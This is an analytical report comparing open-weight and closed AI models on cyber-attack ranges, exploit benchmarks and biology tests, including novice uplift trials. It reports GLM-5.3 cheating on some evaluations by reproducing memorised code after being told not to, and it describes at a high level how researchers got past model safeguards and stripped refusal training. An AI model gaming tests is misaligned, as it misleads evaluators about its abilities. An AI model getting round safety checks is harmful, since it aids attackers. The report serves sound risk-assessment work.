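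The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain few examples of exploit development. If this is right, the safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its abilities to other models. But the accusation is unproven. A simpler explanation is that exploit development may need specialised training that Moonshot had not done, as Z.ai's progress with GLM-5.3 a month later suggests.

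Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected defenders. It was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the range also used to test Kimi K3. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. The table's completion counts for both models come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and the rest of the table comes from the two institutes.

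| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, April 2026) | Not given | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) | Not given | 3 |
| Leading US models in July 2026 (closed) | 28.5 | Up to 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | None reported |

An open-weight model first completed the attack in July, about three months after a closed model did in April. This lag is shorter than any of AISI's estimates, but the lag in reliability was longer. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and got about halfway on average, while Mythos Preview had already completed it in six. As of July, no open-weight model had matched the reliability a closed model had in April.

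A first completion is partly luck. A model with only a 5% chance of success per run has a 40% chance of completing the range at least once in ten runs. Some closed models from before April may also have had a small chance of success but failed by chance. If so, closed models first had the capability earlier than the results show, and the lag was longer. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

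Even so, one success in ten could be enough for someone attacking many poorly protected companies, who could accept failing at most of them.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it network access. The test network "The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive tools, models face no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route through the network.

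### Irregular's longer attacks

Irregular's tests help show whether GLM-5.2 has trouble with long attacks in other settings or only on AISI's range. The company's report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), describes three sets of tests it ran on its own copy of the model.

GLM-5.2 did best on Atomic Tasks, which are self-contained technical problems. It solved three that needed several stages of exploitation and a change of approach after the first idea failed. It solved no tasks on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, where it often scouted the network or completed an early stage but then failed to build on that progress. It also solved no tasks on FrontierCyber, which requires open-ended vulnerability research on real software, though it made some relevant progress.

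Overall, Irregular judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, but less reliable. Those three closed models did better on the multi-stage attacks. Irregular and AISI used different scenarios and got similar results, so GLM-5.2's weakness in sustained attacks was probably real.

By the autumn, that weakness had shrunk. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between machines, reached protected services and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The scenarios differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of such a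 large gap.

Irregular also found that in some tests GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and so reached correct answers without showing the ability being tested. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this cheating and the successful attacks as coming from separate evaluations. The cheating is therefore a reason to distrust tests that check only the final answer, especially those built on public code, but gives less reason to doubt the three completed attacks.

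### GLM-5.3 after its release

GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview's results on exploit development. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times.

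Anthropic also tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concludes that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. The researchers got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their protections on.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete ExploitBench exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. That difference is well within what chance would produce. It also reports that on Binary Exploitation, an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class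 hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos and 0% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Four successes against none is weak evidence by itself, but Kimi K3's zero on this test is consistent with the institutes' finding that it could not finish an exploit on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have moved ahead of the other open-weight models in this skill.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter control of advanced AI, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But Z.ai has a commercial reason to make the same claim about its model's abilities, and CAISI, which does not sell models, also ranked the model first among open-weight models. Z.ai's model resembles Mythos Preview, which dates from April. By July, the leading US models had raised the average ExploitBench score to about 76%.

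Three experiments, two of them by Anthropic, went beyond benchmarks. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, in a session with human researchers, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

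The research organisation Epoch AI ran the third experiment. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before users receive it in an update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use Firefox's published fixes to build attacks. It built working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. The attacks would have let an attacker read a user's files and steal their saved passwords if the user just loaded a malicious page.

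ExploitBench also gives the model the patch, so the Firefox result suggests that the benchmark measures an ability attackers could use. The usual advice to install updates promptly also seems inadequate here, because these users had no update to install. Mozilla and other developers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 trails by four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag, using Epoch's own index of cyber tests. The two organisations use different tests and convert scores into dates differently.

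### Comparison with the cyber thresholds

A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. "The Last Ones" is a poor test of that because its network is deliberately vulnerable.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company with sensitive research, with endpoint protection and separate domains for office work, management and research. The designers left no route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research domain in every completed run. This typically took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

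GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into the hardened range. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in AISI's July study, the same model had the best result of any model on the older range, "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3's single completion is therefore almost no evidence of how it would perform against hardened targets.

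Zero Energy is still easier to break into than a well-run company. Help Net Security lists AISI's caveats, including that no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, a Windows protection was disabled, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

OpenAI has applied the High label to models that would probably fail on Zero Energy. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution, and GPT-5.5 as High in April. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow tasks, and GLM-5.3's reported ExploitBench score is well above the 40.7% that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5. A developer following OpenAI's practice would therefore have had trouble ruling out High for GLM-5.2 in June, and would probably have treated GLM-5.3 as High in August, six months after OpenAI first used the label for cyber. The evidence on long attacks is weaker for both models,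 so someone who put more weight on that part of the definition could reasonably disagree about GLM-5.2.

Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to compare with these results because it concerns how much a model helps people carry out high-impact attacks, while AISI, CAISI and Irregular mostly measured what models can do alone. A model that stalls at step 11 of a cyber range might still be very useful to a skilled intruder who can take over from there.

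GLM-5.3 seems well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It completed an exploit in about one in eight attempts, even when given the flaw and the patch, and it found new browser flaws in a session with expert researchers.

These results are for the models roughly as their developers released them. AISI made no special effort to improve GLM-5.2, and CAISI left the model's refusal training in place. Neither gave it the kind of extra hacking practice that OpenAI gave gpt-oss and Z.ai gave GLM-5.3.

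## Independent tests of biological capability

Outside tests of biological capability, unlike those of hacking, rely mostly on written questions, because nobody can responsibly check a model's advice about a dangerous pathogen by following it. Some tests measure whether the model's answers are correct, while others measure only whether it refuses to answer. Much of the published evidence on open-weight models comes from tests of refusal, which are a poor guide to a model's knowledge.

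### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied four of the biology tests OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. They left out explicitly hazardous material, though the knowledge tested is dual-use.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's first open-weight model, describes the July 2026 version of the test. That version has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

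This makes guessing almost useless. Someone who marked each statement at random would get about 6% of the four-statement questions right, and about 0.1% of the ten-statement ones. It also stretches the differences between test-takers. Suppose a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly 77% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

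0.77^6 ≈ 21%.

At 90% accuracy per statement, the chance of getting every statement in a question right is 53%. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, and the best open-weight models now score above 50%. Such a model might therefore be wrong about one statement in ten, where an expert is wrong about one in four. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the gap in scores.

The VCT gives the model a clear description of the problem and a list of possible answers. A novice in a laboratory would have to notice which details mattered, describe them accurately, and then carry out the advice by hand. Only trials with people can show how much of the model's knowledge a novice could use in practice.

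### Scores of thirteen open-weight models

Reflection AI ran the VCT and three related SecureBio tests on its own model, Beam, and on twelve open-weight models from other developers. Reflection was an outside tester for those twelve, but also a competitor. It had a reason to want them to score high, because it intended to justify releasing Beam by comparing it with models already available.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers more routine laboratory knowledge, and World-Class Biology requires written answers to advanced research problems.

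| Test | Text-only questions | Expert reference | Leading open-weight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%, Inkling 1T 55.5%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52% |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31% | Beam 61%, GLM-5.2 60.7%, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60% |
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3 59.3%, Qwen 3.8 Max 59% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3 47.9%, Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4% |

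The expert reference means different things on different tests. On the VCT, it is the experts' own score, 21.1%. On the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, SecureBio says only that it exceeds the median expert's score, and those experts answered questions matched to their specialities. All thirteen models had to answer every question and still beat the reference on both tests.

The order of the models is much less certain than their lead over the experts. On 107 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 55% could easily score anywhere from 46% to 64%. Reflection ran every test three times, which reduces the effect of variation in a model's answers but not the effect of which questions SecureBio chose to write. GLM-5.2 leads Kimi K3 on the VCT by about six points, or six questions, and the top five models on human pathogens are within one percentage point of each other.

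These scores probably underestimate what the models could do for a determined user. Reflection gave them no browser or other tools on the four tests, although OpenAI had found that a browser was one of the two things that most improved gpt-oss's performance in biology. Reflection also left the models' refusal training in place and, on three of the tests, counted a refusal as a wrong answer. Refusals seem to have had little effect, since on World-Class Biology, where Reflection recorded them separately, Beam declined 4.9% of the time and only one model declined more often.

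The World-Class Biology scores also have a weakness in their marking. Three AI models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) marked the answers by majority vote, and all three were also being tested. They had an expert's explanation and a marking guide for each question, which should limit any favouritism, but a separate panel would have been better.

The tests have changed too much to compare these results with those from 2025. Kimi K3 scored 47.9% on World-Class Biology, the same score reported for OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss a year earlier and below the 54.8% reported for o3. The match is probably a coincidence rather than evidence that open-weight models made no progress in that year, because Reflection used a release of the test from February 2026 and OpenAI had specially trained its model in biology.

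Reflection concluded that Beam added nothing material to what open-weight models could already do in biology. The scores fit that claim about marginal risk, but Reflection did not test any closed models whose developers have added biological safeguards, so the scores can't show how Beam compares with them.

### Closed models with heightened safeguards

Combining Reflection's scores with the closed developers' own would not fill this gap. For example, the virology troubleshooting test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 used images as well as text, while Reflection used only the text questions. A difference between the two sets of scores could come from the questions, the scoring rule or the models.

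The fairest published comparison is on general science. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave the same two tests to two open-weight models and three closed ones, and switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards so that they would not block answers. The first was GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test that non-experts usually fail. The second was the part of FrontierScience based on international science olympiads. Both tests cover physics and chemistry as well as biology.

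| Model | Biological safeguards | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | None once downloaded, except refusal training | 91.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | None once downloaded, except refusal training | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | CB-1 | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Equivalent to ASL-3 | 90.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | High | 95.5% | 79.0% |

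All five models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes them well. On FrontierScience, the open-weight models scored 4.5 to 9.5 points lower than the closed ones. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so chance could easily explain every gap except the one to Mythos Preview, which is borderline.

In mid-2026, the best open-weight models had about as much general scientific knowledge as closed models that had heightened biological safeguards. This makes a large gap between them in hazardous biology less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model can be excellent at olympiad problems and have very little knowledge of how to handle viruses, particularly if its developer filtered the training data.

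SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. Both closed models had heightened biological safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it.

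This is the most direct outside claim about an open-weight model's biological lag, but it is hard to weigh without separate biology scores. "A few months" could also mean anything from two to six, which matters a great deal because the models came out only two months apart.

Refusals may also have affected the comparison. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Outside groups without special access often have this problem with closed models. If they count refusals as failures, a capable, well-protected model looks weak and the open-weight model appears to have caught up. If they drop the refused tasks, the remaining ones are probably the least dangerous and therefore the least useful for judging whether a model is near a dangerous threshold. CAISI could avoid this problem because it had versions of the closed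 models without their outer safeguards.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI instead concluded from the refusals that safeguards matter as much as the model behind them. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," he said. A slightly weaker model that answers everything may well be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses.

### Early claims about DeepSeek-R1

The confusion between a model's willingness and its ability goes back at least to DeepSeek-R1. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek published the weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that a DeepSeek model had done worse than practically any other in Anthropic's safety tests on biological weapons. He said it had no blocks at all against producing the information, which Anthropic had chosen for the tests because it was hard to find on Google or in textbooks.

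Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked or how many of the answers were right. "Worst" referred mainly to the lack of refusals, rather than to the model's ability to help with a weapon. He also said he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet in this respect, though they might become so. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and without scores nobody outside the company could check the result.

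OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss that summer gave better evidence of R1's knowledge. A search product apparently built on R1 reportedly beat the fine-tuned gpt-oss on SecureBio's virology questions, so R1 evidently had substantial knowledge of practical virology. A model that refuses less often and also has this knowledge is a reasonable cause for concern, but it took a second company's tests to show that R1 had the knowledge.

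Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covered a wider group of models. The lab sorted risks into green, yellow and red zones, with yellow meaning that a model needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone. Anthropic had reached a similar finding about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

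### Tests of whether a model will answer

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's general science ability and whether it would answer sensitive biological questions. CAISI wrote a private set of these questions and asked them directly, then with jailbreaks publicly available online. Other AI models graded how often GLM-5.2 complied fully, and CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the responses contained.

GLM-5.2 complied more often and gave more detail than the US models, with or without a jailbreak. It complied less often than the other Chinese models tested. The jailbreaks often made its responses less detailed, so CAISI considered it moderately robust to them.

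CAISI states that this benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". Its parallel test of cyber requests measured detail by the share of relevant keywords in a response, and the biology measure appears to be similar. A page of instructions that used all the right terms but failed at the first step would score higher on detail than two correct sentences that solved the problem, even though the two sentences would be far more useful to someone making a weapon. The result therefore can't show how capable GLM-5.2 is in biology, or how far it trails the US models.

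The models also had different kinds of protection. CAISI tested the US models as the public gets them, with any classifiers their developers had set up for particular subjects, while it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. This is a fair test of what an ordinary user would encounter, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2's refusal training was worse than Claude's or GPT-5.5's, since a classifier could have blocked a request that Claude or GPT-5.5 would have answered.

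For open-weight models, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse, because it used only prompts.

SaferAI found no refusals from GLM-5.2, whereas CAISI found some, probably because they used different kinds of questions. SaferAI's tasks were dual-use, so many may have looked like ordinary research, while CAISI deliberately chose sensitive questions.

BioTIER, the benchmark by Marshall and colleagues, separates these cases more carefully. It has 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer, including safe questions about sensitive subjects. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

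When Reflection AI ran BioTIER on thirteen models, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. All thirteen answered at least 97% of the harmless requests, so the models that refused most were not refusing all biology questions.

These ten include Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which led three of the four knowledge tests between them. A casual user could therefore get answers to most high-risk requests from some of the most knowledgeable open-weight models without modifying them. BioTIER does not measure whether those answers would be correct, because it counts a wrong or incomplete answer as compliance.

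High refusal rates offer little protection against anyone more determined, who can train the refusals away as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### RAND's open-weight study

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, described another study in an October 2026 interview. Her team evaluated a few open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models". The team also found that removing the models' safeguards was trivial and cheap, and that many capable groups could do it.

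The finding about safeguards agrees with several earlier experiments. The capability finding is harder to use because Guerra did not name the models or give scores in the interview. "Comparable" could mean level with the best closed models at the time or with those from six months earlier. Still, the finding comes from an organisation that doesn't sell models, and it is consistent with SaferAI's result.

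Guerra also warned against reading too much into such tests. She said that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, and that a malicious person would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. The risk is very hard to test from start to finish, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of where a model might help.

Two months earlier she had told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast, but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She may have meant that a few dangerous thresholds had already been crossed, or that the most dangerous ones had not. Both readings fit her finding on open-weight models, because those models could be close to the frontier while frontier models still lacked the worst capabilities.

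Written questions also don't measure some of what a model can do with other software. Specialised biological tools, often AI models themselves, can predict or design parts of living things but usually take expertise to operate. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that Guerra also co-wrote, tested whether language models could operate such tools for a user. The models managed the initial steps, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The researchers call for separate tests of whether models can complete actual design work.

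The VCT does not measure how well a model can run the tools. An open-weight model that trails slightly on virology questions might run them just as well, and many of the tools are also free to download.

### Why biology has no equivalent of the cyber series

UK AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and can say which closed model a new open-weight one resembles. CAISI can make similar comparisons. Neither has published a comparable series of results for biology, and when they jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, they reported only on cyber.

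Part of the reason is that correct answers are much harder to verify. A computer can score the VCT as easily as a hacking task, but the score is only evidence of knowledge and doesn't show whether the advice would work. Testing the advice takes laboratory staff, harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials and often weeks of work for each model and task.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Detailed biology questions and answers could help an attacker, and once they are public, developers may accidentally train on them. CAISI keeps its biology questions private and describes them only as sensitive. A malicious user could also use a public ranking to choose which model to download. Cyber rankings carry the same risk, but software companies can respond to the warning by finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. Hospitals and vaccine makers can't respond nearly as fast, so a government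 institute might reasonably decide that publishing biology results would do more harm than good. It may also have run the tests and kept the results private.

The closed developers hold most of the remaining evidence. Marshall and colleagues note that most frontier companies now evaluate biosecurity risks with proprietary tests, and that existing benchmarks are often small or narrow. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's on ChatGPT agent depended partly on such tests, so outsiders can't run the same tests on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 to see whether the results would lead to the same decision. Paskov and colleagues found that most open-weight developers used none of the evaluation approaches suited to published weights, so there would be little to compare even if the closed developers shared more.

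To estimate how far open-weight models lag, a tester has to give old closed models and new open-weight ones the same questions. SecureBio issued new versions of its virology and human pathogen tests in July 2026, so scores from 2025 can't be compared with scores on the new versions. Someone would have to run the new versions on Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and their successors, without the classifiers that would block some of the answers. The four tests that Reflection used have only 503 text questions in total, so the computing would cost very little. Access to the models without classifiers is harder to get, because only the developers can grant it.

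## Trials with people and recorded misuse

The developers' thresholds for novices concern uplift, which depends on both the quality of a model's answers and what people manage to do with them.

A model can score highly and still provide little uplift, partly because novices have trouble spotting bad advice. Suppose a project needs ten decisions, a model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the work. Someone who follows every suggestion has a 0.9^10 ≈ 35% chance of getting all ten right. An expert who corrects four out of five of the model's mistakes has a 0.98^10 ≈ 82% chance. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

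Test scores can also underestimate uplift. A person can question several models for hours and compare their answers, while most benchmarks allow one attempt at each question.

### The Active Site trial

The largest trial of novice uplift in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers.

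*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions in which participants worked alone. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its known genetic code. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

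Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

Some of the other results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps and found the AI group ahead on 21. Because a person who gives up early in a task misses every later step, these results aren't independent and are weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be.

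The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibilities that AI had no effect or made success less likely, though they estimated an 85.5% probability that it helped. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

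Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so many of them probably got less from the models than a skilled user would have.

### What the trial could detect

Active Site sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31 people) would complete the core sequence. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial could detect only very large effects.

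Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance of detection would have been 73%. The result is therefore good evidence against the rise to 40% that the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

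The trial was easier than making a weapon in several ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The virus was harmless, and future trials will probably have the same limitation, because making parts of a real weapon to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. But Luca Righetti, a senior author, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices managed to make a virus.

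In other ways the trial may have underestimated the danger. Participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory and four hours of training in using AI, and a determined person could spend much longer on both. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, was one of two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The advance registration and blind assessment also left a funder little room to influence the result.

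### Novices at a computer

A second study from February 2026 found much larger uplift with many of the same models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The researchers came mainly from the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio.

Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience took on longer coding and design problems, and most did only one. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. These are some of the average scores:

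| Test (scores in %) | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7 | 77.8 | Not given |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | Not given |

Across all the tests, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

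The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model got 49% and the assisted novices got 25%. The novices could have improved their scores by copying the model's answers more often, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This makes the study closer to a benchmark than to a laboratory trial, because copying a correct answer is enough on a written test, but people in a laboratory still have to carry out the advice.

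Long-Form Virology, the one exception to the gains, covers the design side of the kind of work Active Site tested. But it is a poor guide to uplift, because every participant received the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of the advantage of having a model, and because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The study has other weaknesses. Ten people produced all the written and multiple-choice results, everyone knew whether they had AI, and some participants had previously worked on testing models. But the rise from 5% to 28% on the virology test is too large for these problems alone to explain. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a great deal with answering questions about biology and much less with practical work.

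About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. The closed models of 2025 evidently answered many dual-use questions, so some of this help was available without open weights.

### Bad advice or inexperienced hands

Whether the effect in the laboratory stays small with later models depends on why novices failed. If they lacked practical skill, better answers might not help them much, but if the models gave them wrong answers, a better model could make a large difference.

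*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The analysis includes a close look at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments and find a suitable way to join them before starting any laboratory work. This part needs only a computer, so a good model should be able to help.

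| Stage of the DNA assembly task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, but many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Of the people counted as ready for the laboratory work, about 21% succeeded at it under the original count and 41% under the new count.

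Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to the new analysis, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better.

If all 60 people had used the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the wrong fragments may also have been worse at laboratory work. DNA assembly was also only one of three core tasks. Twelve people in the AI group completed it but only four completed all three, so better advice on assembly would still have left other obstacles.

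SecureBio has some stake in the question because it wrote several of the benchmarks whose relevance the trial put in doubt. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by three SecureBio scientists and their colleagues, goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But almost nobody completed the full sequence.

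### What the trials imply for open-weight models

Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology. In the Active Site trial, these and other models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, even without classifiers. Matching these models therefore does not show that an open-weight model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. This is consistent with the safeguards, which were adopted as a precaution.

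Anthropic has since become more confident about the limits of its 2025 models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. But Anthropic had designed its safeguards for those models mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so an assessment about experts doesn't settle whether the safeguards were necessary.

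The trial is much less reassuring about the open-weight models of 2026. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out about a year after it began, and GLM-5.2 scores nearly as well on general science as some closed models from 2026. If newer models in general no longer make the mistakes that held novices back, the best open-weight ones may not either. A developer with access to the trial's transcripts could check part of this with little effort by giving its model the novices' prompts. Active Site also did not test malicious fine-tuning.

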